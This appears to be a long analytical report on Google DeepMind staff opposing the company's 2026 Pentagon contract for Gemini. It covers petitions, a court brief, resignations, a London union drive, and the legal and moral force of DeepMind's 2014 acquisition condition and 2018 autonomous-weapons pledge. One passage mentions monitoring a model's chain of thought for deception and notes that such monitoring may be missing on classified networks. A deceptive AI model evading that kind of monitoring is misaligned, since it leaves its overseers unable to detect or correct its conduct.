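Four people told TIME that by August Google had done none of the things the signatories asked for. A spokesperson repeated that the Israeli contract was not aimed at sensitive or classified work relevant to weapons or intelligence. One signatory called Google's statement on the contract "so specifically unspecific" that nobody knew what it meant. Six months later Google dropped the weapons ban that staff had appealed to.

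### The petition to Jeff Dean

In February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, and the press reported that Google was close to its own deal. On 26 February Alex Turner, the research scientist who later resigned, urged colleagues in one of the lab's discussion channels to stand with Anthropic. He warned that "lawful" uses could include mass surveillance with AI and lethal autonomous weapons. The message received more than 125 heart reactions. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he wrote privately to people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 people at the lab and in Google's research division had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

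In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner explains the choice of Dean. He thought Google would not much mind losing a hundred ordinary research engineers, but would be badly hurt by losing a co-leader of Gemini. He also distrusted large coalitions of senior staff, because Google could offer a few of them retention bonuses and the rest would then doubt that anyone else would leave.

The petition's limits on surveillance protected only Americans, which matched Anthropic's terms. Turner later regretted asking for so little before negotiations had even begun.

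He also looked for help outside Google, without much success. At a conference in Paris that week, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had helped announce the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons, agreed to seek a statement from the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he helps lead. The association also promised to poll its members. By Turner's account, the association neither issued a statement nor polled its members.

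### The court brief

On 9 March Dean signed the brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had put it together. Eighteen of the signatories worked at Google DeepMind, and Turner says he recruited eight of them. The brief supported a competitor's right to set limits and contained no requests of Google.

Turner also sent several memos urging Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's own name. He argued that if the threat against Anthropic succeeded, the government could use the same threat in every future negotiation with Google. Microsoft filed a brief, but Google did not.

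The employees' brief probably affected how the Pentagon saw Google. On 18 March the New York Times reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company, partly because it had dropped Project Maven after staff protests in 2018. A former official said that the brief had reminded these officials of the protests, and that some in the administration feared Google might pull out again.

Turner thinks his recruiting added to this wariness. That is plausible, since he had brought in Dean and nearly half of the Google signatories. But the Pentagon signed with Google less than six weeks later. The brief may have worked against its signatories' aims, because officials who worried that Google would back out had more reason to insist that it give up any veto. No public record of the negotiations shows whether this happened.

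### Turner's 25-page proposal

Turner expected that if Dean simply told Pichai not to sign a bad deal, Google would sign one that only looked better. In March, Turner used vacation days to draft an alternative. It included limits on what the military could do with Gemini and a system for reviewing contracts inside Google.

A seven-member Review Body would examine contracts and privately advise the chief scientist and Pichai. The chief scientist would appoint its members, two of them from Google Cloud. Members would step aside only from their own deals, and a review could delay a contract by at most 10 days. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but a yearly report to all the company's AI employees would disclose it. To dissolve the body, Google would have to give notice and reveal any outstanding findings that it had broken the rules.

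The Review Body could not have blocked the Pentagon agreement. Turner meant it to slow decisions down and make it harder for Google to drop a commitment quietly, as it had the weapons ban. This would still have been an improvement for staff, because Google did not announce the agreement internally and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. But employees might have waited most of a year for the report, and the public would not have received it.

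The design also depended heavily on the chief scientist, who would appoint the members. Turner writes that it assumed only that the chief scientist would be reasonable for long enough to do so. Dean, who held that post, left Google in August, so his successor would have made any later appointments.

Turner suggested over lunch that Dean lead the body, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis had referred the proposal to policy staff, and it stalled there too, even though Turner had warned them that the Pentagon wanted every AI supplier to accept "any lawful use" by 8 July and had offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions.

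Outsiders cannot check most of this. The brief is public and the New York Times reported on the petition, but Turner is the only source for the conversations with Hassabis, the policy staff and other managers. He has also declined to describe most of what Dean told him at lunch. Turner had a strong view of how these people should have acted, and they might remember events differently. In his favour, he admits to mistakes of his own.

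### The letter to Pichai

More than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai on 27 April, asking him to reject classified military work. They came from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google Cloud is the division that sells Gemini to the military.

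Staff mainly argued that nobody at Google could see what the military did with Gemini on a secret network. One organiser feared Gemini might help profile individuals or target innocent civilians.

The organisers said that Google had proposed terms to prevent domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, while the Pentagon wanted "all lawful uses". They considered even Google's version unenforceable, because Pentagon policy bars outside companies from imposing controls on its AI systems. If they were right about the negotiations, Google asked for a prohibition but accepted a weaker statement that Gemini "should not" be used in these ways. But Google may have proposed that weaker wording from the start, and the organisers may have made it sound stronger than it was. Nobody has published the drafts.

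Google signed the agreement the same day, so the letter almost certainly came too late to affect the terms. Kent Walker sent staff the closest thing to a reply the next day, a message defending military work in general.

Turner signed the letter, although he did not think that refusing all classified work was the right limit. His own proposal would have allowed missile defence, for example, which a blanket refusal would rule out if the work was classified. But a blanket refusal would be much easier to enforce, because Google would not need to check how the military was using Gemini.

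By early May the letter had about 1,000 signatures, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan. The researcher conceded that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run on a drone, but said the greater danger was that agreements like Google's would become normal and that companies would struggle to tighten the terms once their models were more capable.

Google DeepMind's safety plans include monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it is deceiving people. Another of Turner's technical objections is that by default nobody on a classified network would be trained to do this, and Google's own specialists could not do it from outside. He is guessing about the Pentagon's arrangements, and he hopes the military will develop the expertise itself. The concern applies even to harmless office work, because a deceptive model could cause trouble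 whatever its users had asked it to do.

### Three resignations and an essay

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security at Google, announced his resignation in June 2026. In a farewell note headed "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", he called his departure "unavoidable" after the Pentagon agreement, according to Business Today (2026). He also accused managers of quietly dropping the company's carbon-neutrality goal because of AI's energy use. TechSpot reported that Mayrhofer joined Google in 2017 and describes himself as a pacifist, so he might also have objected to a much more restrictive military contract.

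Turner left on 9 June without another job. He had already wondered whether he could do better safety work elsewhere, but thinks he would have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. When he published his essay, Mayrhofer was the only other person he knew of who had left over the deal.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at the lab's London headquarters, followed in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on AI for routing electricity through power grids. Her doubts began with Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after the Pentagon agreement became public, she stopped working, taking sick leave and holiday. Her objection went further than Turner's. In her resignation letter, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in present-day society would "definitely be a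 net evil", which suggests that better contract terms would not have kept her.

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, criticised the lab's approach in an essay called "Trust is not Governance" while he still worked there. According to Turner, he and Kirsch independently concluded that Hassabis's seat at the table had produced too little to justify relying on it. Kirsch's criticism is harder to dismiss as a parting shot, since he still had to work with the people it concerned.

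Other employees may find it hard to follow his example. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that London staff were complaining in November about legally binding limits on what they may say publicly about AI. This may be one reason the most detailed public objections have come from people who left.

### The union drive in London

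In early May 2026, staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, as their representatives. In a vote of CWU members at the lab, 98% supported the bid, according to Nolan (2026), *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. These members could be expected to support it, since they had already joined a union, and there was no vote among all of the roughly 1,000 staff the unions hoped to represent.

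The CWU said the workers wanted the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military to stop using Google's AI. They also asked Google to restore its ban on weapons and certain surveillance, set up an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse on moral grounds to work on a project. The campaign was to include "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on core products such as Gemini.

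Google replied that there had been no vote to unionise and that it valued "constructive dialogue with employees". Meetings followed but produced no agreement. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. John Chadfield of the CWU complained that management had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026, relaying a report by WIRED). A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and listened to staff who wanted a union and staff who opposed one.

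On 1 December, Steinhorn (2026) wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the staff would vote "soon", and put the number of employees involved at 1,200. It is unclear whether the committee had formally ordered a ballot by then. Two organisers told her they hoped more than half of the office would take part. Much of the initial motivation came from the Israeli military's use of the lab's technology in Gaza, but one of the organisers had joined because of a broader concern that AI helps authoritarian governments, and included the American government among them.

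If the unions win, Google will have to recognise them, but it may not have to negotiate over its work for the Pentagon. British law has traditionally required employers to negotiate with a union recognised in this way only over pay, hours and holidays. The unions could still ask for an ethics body or a right to refuse military projects, but they would probably have to pressure Google to agree.

A right to refuse would also do little by itself to stop a sale. Most people who improve Gemini are not working on a military project, but Google Cloud can later sell the model to an army. To keep their work away from the Pentagon, employees might have to refuse to work on Gemini at all, roughly as they would in a research strike. If enough of them did this for long enough, it would hurt Google far more than a petition does.

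Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026).

### Why 2018 was different

The 2018 petition against Project Maven had about 4,000 signatures, while the April 2026 letter had over 600 when Google signed the deal and about 1,000 a week later. This may be partly because fewer people knew what was happening. The researcher who spoke to Nolan said some staff had not heard of the letter because nobody discussed the matter in internal communications.

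Google had also made protests harder to organise. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company responded to that dispute by closing its internal social network and many of its internal mailing lists. Staff could still collect signatures quickly for the February petition, but Turner had to gather many of them through private messages.

Laura Nolan also thought that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position. People who fear for their jobs are less likely to sign a letter criticising their employer, and a company planning to replace some engineers with AI has less reason to worry that they might leave. Still, more than 4,500 workers signed a petition about the layoffs in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *Over 4,500 Google workers demand layoff protections* (2026), so fear of signing cannot be the whole explanation for the smaller number in April. But the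 layoff petition probably appealed to many people who had no view on military AI.

The job market should matter less for the researchers Google most wants to keep. If Turner was right about Dean's importance, a threat by Dean to leave could have given Google a strong reason not to sign the Pentagon agreement, but there is no public evidence that he made one.

Government pressure probably mattered more than any of this. The Pentagon did not punish Google for leaving Maven, and by 2022 it had chosen the company to compete for cloud orders. By April 2026, Pichai had to weigh the anger of some employees against the risk that the government would treat Google as it had treated Anthropic.

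Google could also tell its staff that its rivals OpenAI and xAI had already accepted "any lawful use" in their own deals. It had less of an excuse in 2018, when the contract was for a specific drone project that few people outside the company knew about. By 2026 Google had also spent several years rebuilding its military business, so it had more to lose.

It is hard to know how many employees support military work. About 95% of the lab's staff did not sign the 2024 letter, but some of them may have agreed with it and kept quiet. Staff who oppose the union may have reasons unrelated to military work. Outside Google, DeepLearning.AI argued that democracies have a right to defend themselves. That is a strong objection to refusing every military contract, which is roughly what the 2024 letter and the union's first demand amount to, but a weaker objection to Turner's proposal, which would have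 let Google help with defence.

OpenAI's experience suggests that protest can still have some effect. After OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. According to Nolan, Sam Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Google's agreement was probably more permissive but attracted much less attention. Customer pressure may explain the difference, since OpenAI depends heavily on ChatGPT, while Google earns most of its money from other products.

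## Do the 2014 condition and the 2018 pledge still bind anyone?

No employee appears to have sued Google over either promise, and a lawsuit would probably fail. The 2014 condition may still bind Google legally, but normally only the people and companies that signed the contract could enforce it, and those with a known stake have little reason to try. The 2018 pledge is almost certainly not a contract. Morally, though, the pledge is more likely to still bind, because nobody has released its signatories, while the people Google made its promise to in 2014 may have released Google from it.

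The legal conclusions about the 2014 condition all depend on assumptions, because nobody has published the contract or disclosed which law governs it. DeepMind was a London company and Google is based in California, so English and Californian law are both plausible.

### Who could sue over the 2014 condition

In a share purchase, the contract is between the buyer and the shareholders who sell, and the acquired company is often not a party. DeepMind's sellers presumably included its founders and outside investors such as Peter Thiel, who had supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million that Hodson reports DeepMind raised. Some early employees probably sold shares or options too, since Hodson writes that they and the founders were nearing the date when they could leave with their money from the acquisition.

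If the condition is a term of that sale, any seller who received the promise could in principle sue, but several may have reasons not to. Hassabis and Legg still work for Google, and Suleyman works for Microsoft, which has accepted similar Pentagon terms. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells the Pentagon its Maven targeting software. Elon Musk, another early investor, might want to sue a competitor, but his company xAI has also agreed to "any lawful use".

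The condition may instead be in a separate contract between Google and DeepMind itself, like the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement apparently was. In that case DeepMind would have the right to sue, but its directors would have to approve a lawsuit against Google, which owns DeepMind and can replace them. Lawyers can prevent this problem, for example with a "golden share", which lets an outsider veto certain decisions, but nobody has reported that DeepMind had one.

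The condition may also never have been in any contract. The Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* quotes Hassabis telling an audience, almost two years after the sale, "We had already ruled out obvious things such as military or intelligence applications". That could describe a policy DeepMind set for itself before Google got involved, which Google would have had no legal duty to keep. Other accounts put the condition in the acquisition agreement, so it was more likely a contract term.

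Even a seller with a good claim might win very little. Damages compensate for loss, and someone who sold their DeepMind shares in 2014 loses no money when an army uses Gemini. The useful remedy would be an injunction, a court order to stop. English courts grant injunctions fairly readily to enforce a promise not to do a particular thing. But a judge might refuse one to a seller who had waited years to complain, and would hesitate before cutting off a government's classified computer system.

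The promise's age does not necessarily prevent a lawsuit. In England, a claimant usually has six years from the breach to sue, or 12 if the parties signed the contract as a deed. In California, the limit for a written contract is usually four years. One of DeepMind's sellers could therefore still sue over the 2026 agreement if the condition had no end date and each new military sale is a new breach.

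### How Google could have escaped the condition

The parties to a contract can change or cancel any term if they all agree, without telling the public. In a sale with many shareholders, one representative can often agree on behalf of the rest. A source close to the company told Hodson that by 2019 Alphabet had pushed back the founders' final payouts by two years. If so, the two sides were still adjusting the deal five years after they made it and could have dropped the military condition at the same time, though there is no evidence that they did.

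Someone can also waive a contractual right by knowing about a breach and acting as though the right no longer matters. Google's lawyers could point out that Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement of the new AI Principles and defended the change when Perrigo asked him about the contract. This would be fairly strong evidence that Hassabis waived any right he had, but much weaker evidence against Legg, Suleyman or an outside investor, unless the contract let Hassabis act for them.

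Hassabis's argument that the world has become more dangerous would probably not help Google in court. Under English law, a contract ends when an unforeseen event makes it impossible to perform or makes performance radically different from what the parties agreed. It doesn't end just because keeping the promise has become expensive or unwise, and Google could always have kept this promise by declining to sell.

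Google's agreement with the Pentagon would not cancel an earlier promise to someone else. If the 2014 condition is still in force, Google has made two conflicting commitments and could be liable for breaking one of them.

### Whether staff or the public could enforce it

A 1999 English statute lets someone outside a contract enforce one of its terms if the contract expressly says they may, or if the term is meant to benefit them and the contract identifies them by name, class or description. DeepMind's founders may well have wanted to protect the public, but a court is unlikely to accept "the public" as a class, and companies routinely exclude the statute from their contracts. American courts similarly ask whether the parties intended to benefit the person suing.

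Employees who joined after the sale have much the same problem. Being a DeepMind researcher, or having joined because of the condition, would not be enough. An early employee who sold shares in 2014 would be better placed, because they might be a party to the contract.

### The merger and "DeepMind's technology"

Since the 2023 merger, whether the 2014 condition covers Gemini depends on how the contract defined the technology it restricted. If the condition covered a list of code and patents that existed in 2014, it probably applies to little or nothing in Gemini. If it covered whatever the DeepMind company later created, the answer might depend on which Google subsidiary employs a given researcher or owns a given piece of software, and Google can arrange both as it likes. If it covered anything that builds on DeepMind's work, it very probably applies to Gemini.

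Parties that foresee a reorganisation often make their promises bind "successors and assigns" too, meaning whoever takes over the business or its property. Senior barristers, who would have thought of this, reportedly drafted DeepMind's Review Agreement. Courts are also reluctant to read a contract in a way that lets one side escape its obligations through its own actions. Both points favour the founders, but neither would overcome a narrow definition in the agreement.

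In an August 2026 memo to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis treated the present lab and the old company as one organisation. Pichai wrote that Koray Kavukcuoglu had been "at DeepMind since its early days" and counted 13 years there, and Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google". The memo doesn't define a contract term, but Google would still have some trouble persuading a judge that Gemini is not, in Hassabis's old phrase, technology "coming out of DeepMind".

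### Why the 2018 pledge is not a contract

In a contract, each side normally gives or promises something in return for what it gets. Nobody gave DeepMind anything for signing the pledge. The signatories write that "we opt to hold ourselves to a high standard", which sounds like a rule they were setting for themselves. The Future of Life Institute's sign-up form asks people to add their names "to express your support", as a petition would. A court would probably conclude that nobody who filled it in meant to take on a legal duty.

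DeepMind didn't make its 2018 promise depend on anyone else's, and the pledge's text gives signatories no rights against one another. It is therefore hard to read the pledge as a bargain in which each signatory promised because the others did.

American courts sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain if somebody has relied on it. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* traces the rule partly to gifts promised to churches and schools. For instance, a parishioner might promise $100 towards a meetinghouse, and the church would collect similar pledges from 49 others and start building. Because the church had relied on the pledges, it could be unjust to let the donors back out.

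A researcher who turned down a better-paid job to join DeepMind because of its pledge could try the same argument. The researcher would have to show that DeepMind should have expected people to rely on the pledge this way, and that only enforcement could avoid an injustice. Even then, a court would be more likely to award money than to order Google to leave a Pentagon contract. English law is stricter because this kind of reliance can generally be used only to defend against a claim, not to bring one.

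Making a promise with no intention of keeping it can also be fraud. That argument seems hopeless here, because weeks before signing, DeepMind's executives had said they were completely opposed to military work.

### Could a broken pledge count as deception?

Consumer-protection law is a more promising route because it doesn't require a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on matters such as testing their AI models. The announcement included no means of enforcement, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that making the commitments public exposed the companies to FTC action if they broke them.

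Another law firm, Kelley Drye, was more confident. Its *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* argued that the FTC can act on a promise to consumers wherever a company makes it, including in a blog post or at a public event. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary rules for handling Europeans' data. It considers the overall impression a statement would leave on an ordinary consumer, so vague drafting is not a complete defence. American states have nearly identical powers.

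A case based on the autonomous weapons pledge would be much harder to win than those privacy cases, because people disagree about what it means to "support" a weapon, whereas it is clearer whether a company met the requirements of a data programme. There is also no public evidence that anyone has used Gemini in an autonomous weapon.

The statement must also matter to consumers. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes the test as whether a "material" claim or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and an analysis from Stanford Law School adds that it must be likely to affect what the consumer does. Some people may have chosen Gemini because DeepMind had renounced lethal autonomous weapons, but probably not many. Google could also argue that it removed its weapons ban publicly, so customers since February 2025 are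 less likely to have been misled.

The proposed FTC policy, published on 1 July 2026, wouldn't change this much. It would apply the deception rule to companies that secretly steer their AI's answers away from what users want. It covers what a model tells its users, not which armies may buy it. The FTC would also have to challenge a sale that another part of the same government had sought. A state could sue instead, but judges have tested this use of the law less often than the number of cases suggests, because most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, as Kelley Drye concedes.

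Investors would find it even harder to enforce these promises. Under American securities law, they would generally have to prove that Alphabet knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important, and that they lost money as a result. Alphabet never signed the pledge, and American courts have tended to treat broad ethical statements as aspirations. In 2017, a federal appeals court in California rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had defrauded shareholders by promoting its ethics code while its chief executive was breaking it. A specific false statement would carry greater legal risk, such as a claim in a financial filing that no military customer could use Gemini for targeting. Google doesn't appear to have made such a statement.

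Better drafting might have made the pledge easier to enforce. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually made those commitments and recommended clearer wording and a way for the public to check compliance, both of which the autonomous weapons pledge lacks. The study also warned that commitments lose their integrity when companies claim to have kept them based only on their own judgment.

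### Who can let Google off its 2014 promise

Breaking a promise can be wrong even if no court would enforce it. Philosophers usually hold that a promise is owed to someone, who can cancel it. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick listed the conditions under which nearly everyone agrees that a promise binds. One is that the person who received the promise can still release the promiser but does not want to.

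Google made the 2014 promise to DeepMind's founders and perhaps to the other sellers. If all of them agreed to drop it, Google did not break that promise by selling Gemini to the Pentagon, although the sale might be wrong for other reasons. Hassabis has acted as though he has agreed. Legg and Suleyman haven't said anything in public, but their silence doesn't necessarily mean they have agreed.

Hassabis's agreement would also count for less than an outsider's, because he worked for Google and depended on it for computing power. He was rich, famous and free to leave, so this wasn't coercion. But when a company gains control over the person it made a promise to, it can get that person's consent unusually easily.

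Some people also relied on the promise though it was not made to them. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that breaking a promise is wrong because the promiser has led someone to depend on it. Hassabis told the public that DeepMind's technology would not go to armies or spies, and some researchers may have taken jobs there for that reason. He was describing Google's promise, not making a new one, so it would be too strong to say he owed those researchers a permanent ban. But he did owe them notice and some explanation if the condition ended. Nobody at Google appears to have given them either.

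### When changed circumstances excuse a broken promise

Hassabis's best moral defence is the one he gave Perrigo, that the world has become more dangerous and that capable AI is now widely available. Sidgwick's list leaves room for this defence, since he thought people no longer agree that a promise binds once circumstances have materially changed.

A promise not to sell AI to armies makes no difference until armies want it, which they didn't in 2014. International danger makes them want it more, so if such danger were enough to end the condition, the condition would have applied only when it made no difference. Still, the founders might have agreed to an exception for a grave threat to democracy if someone had suggested it in 2014.

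How far the spread of other companies' models excuses Google depends on the condition's purpose. If the founders wanted to keep powerful AI out of military hands altogether, they have failed, and holding Google to the condition achieves little. But if they wanted DeepMind's own researchers to have no part in war, it doesn't matter what other companies sell. Hassabis's original sentence was about technology from DeepMind, which fits the second purpose a little better.

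An emergency can also justify breaking a promise without cancelling it. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but still owes the friend a call and should turn up next week. If Google DeepMind were the only organization able to help an army detect an engineered virus, it should probably help, whatever anyone agreed in 2014, but the emergency would excuse only that work.

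This excuse is weaker for breaking the 2018 pledge. The signatories cited the danger of an arms race, so they can't plausibly say they failed to foresee rivalry between countries. They also said they were acting because certain laws didn't exist, and those laws still don't.

### Whether a promise survives new management

People expect an organisation's promises to outlast the people who make them. A new chief executive can't disown the company's debts or pensions because somebody else agreed to them. Otherwise, people could hardly rely on an organisation's word, because they would have to guess how long its current managers would stay. So when Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind in August 2026, he also took over its pledge, whether or not he would have signed it himself. According to Pichai and Hassabis, he had joined the company before Google bought it.

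The merger with Google Brain is a harder case. Google Brain never signed the pledge as an organisation, and its researchers could fairly object that nobody asked them. But a business that absorbs another usually takes on its obligations as well as its assets. The merged lab kept DeepMind's name and leader and takes credit for DeepMind's achievements, so it would be odd if it didn't also inherit the promises that helped build DeepMind's reputation. The pledge therefore probably still binds Google DeepMind morally, but not Google as a whole.

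The founders' and researchers' individual promises are simpler, because they still apply when a person changes jobs. Hassabis no longer runs the lab, but Pichai wrote that he would go on "advising across models and research", so he may still be contributing to Gemini. Jeff Dean has left Google, but according to Pichai and Hassabis, Google is a founding investor in his new company and will work with it on a research framework for machine-learning systems. This is far from building a weapon, but on a very broad reading of "support", leaving Google may not have been enough to keep his promise.

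Nobody can release the signatories from the 2018 pledge, because they made it to the public, and perhaps to one another. The Future of Life Institute only organised it. The signatories published the pledge, asked companies and governments to join them, and accepted the credit. This weakens the objection that a promise to nobody in particular is like a personal resolution, which people may abandon whenever they like.

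### Turner's three options

Turner wants signatories who still work at Google to explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, explain why they no longer hold to it, or quit, rather than stay silent.

This demand rests on Turner's broad reading of "support", under which senior signatories appear to support the weapons when they help build the AI that Google sells to the Pentagon. Turner argues that even if Hassabis and Dean did everything they could to stop the deal and lost, they had still taken a pledge, and the point of a pledge is that it binds when keeping it requires personal sacrifice.

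Turner is right that signatories are still bound by the pledge after losing an internal argument. They made a promise about their own conduct, so arguing against a project doesn't excuse working on it. But this also means they didn't promise to stop Google from signing the contract. However bad the contract is, a signatory whose own work contributes nothing to the weapons can keep the pledge without resigning.

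The second option, openly renouncing the promise, doesn't give anyone the right to break it. A borrower who announces that he no longer believes in repayment still owes the money. Open renunciation is honest, and it keeps other people from relying on the promise in future. Turner may mean only that this is better than pretending to hold to the promise, which is true.

He also worries about later promises. If signatories stay silent while their company sells unrestricted AI to an army, he argues, governments and companies will learn that AI researchers don't act even when someone crosses their clearest line, and will take the next commitment less seriously. He offers no evidence for the prediction beyond this episode, but it is plausible, and a short public explanation would do a good deal to prevent the damage.

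### The best defence of staying

A signatory could make a respectable case for the first option. Gemini is a general tool, and nearly everything the Pentagon is known to do with it is office work. The law allows the Pentagon to use it in ways that Google might dislike, but selling a tool is not the same as supporting every use of it. Nobody thinks that an electricity company supports autonomous weapons because it powers an air base, or that a software company does because officers plan operations in its spreadsheets. If "support" were defined that broadly, paying taxes would count as support too, and hardly any taxpayers could have signed.

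The case depends on what the seller knows and does. Suppose a shopkeeper has promised not to support poaching. She can sell rope to strangers with a clear conscience, although some may be poachers. Her position is worse if a customer tells her he may use the rope for poaching wherever the law permits it, refuses to rule it out, and asks her to agree never to check. It is even worse if she also offers to cut the rope to the length he needs.

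Google's position partly resembles the later versions. The Decoder notes that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Google's contract discourages them, so the company plainly foresaw the possibility, and it agreed to help adjust Gemini's safety settings. A signatory can still point out that foreseeing a use is different from knowing it will happen, and that a model as large as Gemini is poorly suited to steering a drone.

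On the present evidence, the best defence of staying is good enough for most signatories at the lab, whose work is remote from any weapon. It is weaker for the people who lead Gemini, and it would fail for anyone who knowingly adjusted the model for an autonomous weapon. Turner's demand is therefore easier to meet than it sounds, because the defence takes only a paragraph to write and publishing it would satisfy his first option. No senior signatory at Google appears to have published one.

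### Four cases

The table applies each rule to four hypothetical uses of Gemini. In each case, the Pentagon wants Gemini for the task, Google knows this, and nobody at Google adapts the model for it. The images come from a foreign battlefield, and the drone attacks people. "Barred" means that supplying Gemini for the task would break the rule.

| Rule | Drafting documents | Sorting surveillance images | Ranking targets for human approval | Drone that picks and attacks targets itself |
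|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 condition, as Hassabis stated it | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| 2018 pledge, narrow reading | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| 2018 pledge, broad reading | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if a person really decides | Barred |
| Google's 2018 principles | Allowed | Probably allowed | Probably barred | Barred |
| Google's 2025 principles | Allowed | Allowed if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Allowed if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Allowed if benefits substantially outweigh risks |
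| Classified agreement | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but discouraged without appropriate oversight | Allowed if lawful, but discouraged without appropriate oversight |

The 2014 condition, as Hassabis described it, bans a kind of customer, while every other rule concerns a kind of use. It is therefore the only rule that bars the Pentagon from using Gemini to draft documents, which is also the use with the best public evidence. If the condition still binds Google and covers Gemini, the Pentagon's ordinary paperwork is enough to breach it, without any proof about weapons.

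The images would be a harder case if they showed Americans in the United States. Google's 2018 exclusion for surveillance might well have covered mass monitoring of a country's own citizens, whereas the classified agreement only advises against it. The pledge doesn't cover either case, since it mentions surveillance only as something that would make autonomous weapons more dangerous.

The rules differ most on software that ranks targets. The 2018 principles probably barred it, because a list of whom to attack comes very close to directly facilitating injury, even if an officer approves each name. Whether the pledge allows it depends on whether a person makes the final decision, according to the definition in Conn's press release. An officer who studies the evidence and rejects doubtful targets is making that decision, so the pledge permits the software. If the officer's approval is only a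 formality, a signatory who reads the pledge broadly should refuse to supply the software. A narrow reading still allows the sale, because the signatory has not built a weapon.

Even the narrow reading is hard to apply to the drone. A supplier that sells only a standard product has arguably still joined the project if it knows its model will select the people the drone kills.

The assumption that Google knows about the task matters most, because on a classified network it usually wouldn't. A signatory could then truthfully say they had never knowingly supplied an autonomous weapon. Whether they had kept the pledge would depend on how responsible they were for not knowing. The 2014 condition, as Hassabis worded it, avoids this problem because it ruled out military use whether or not Google knew the details.
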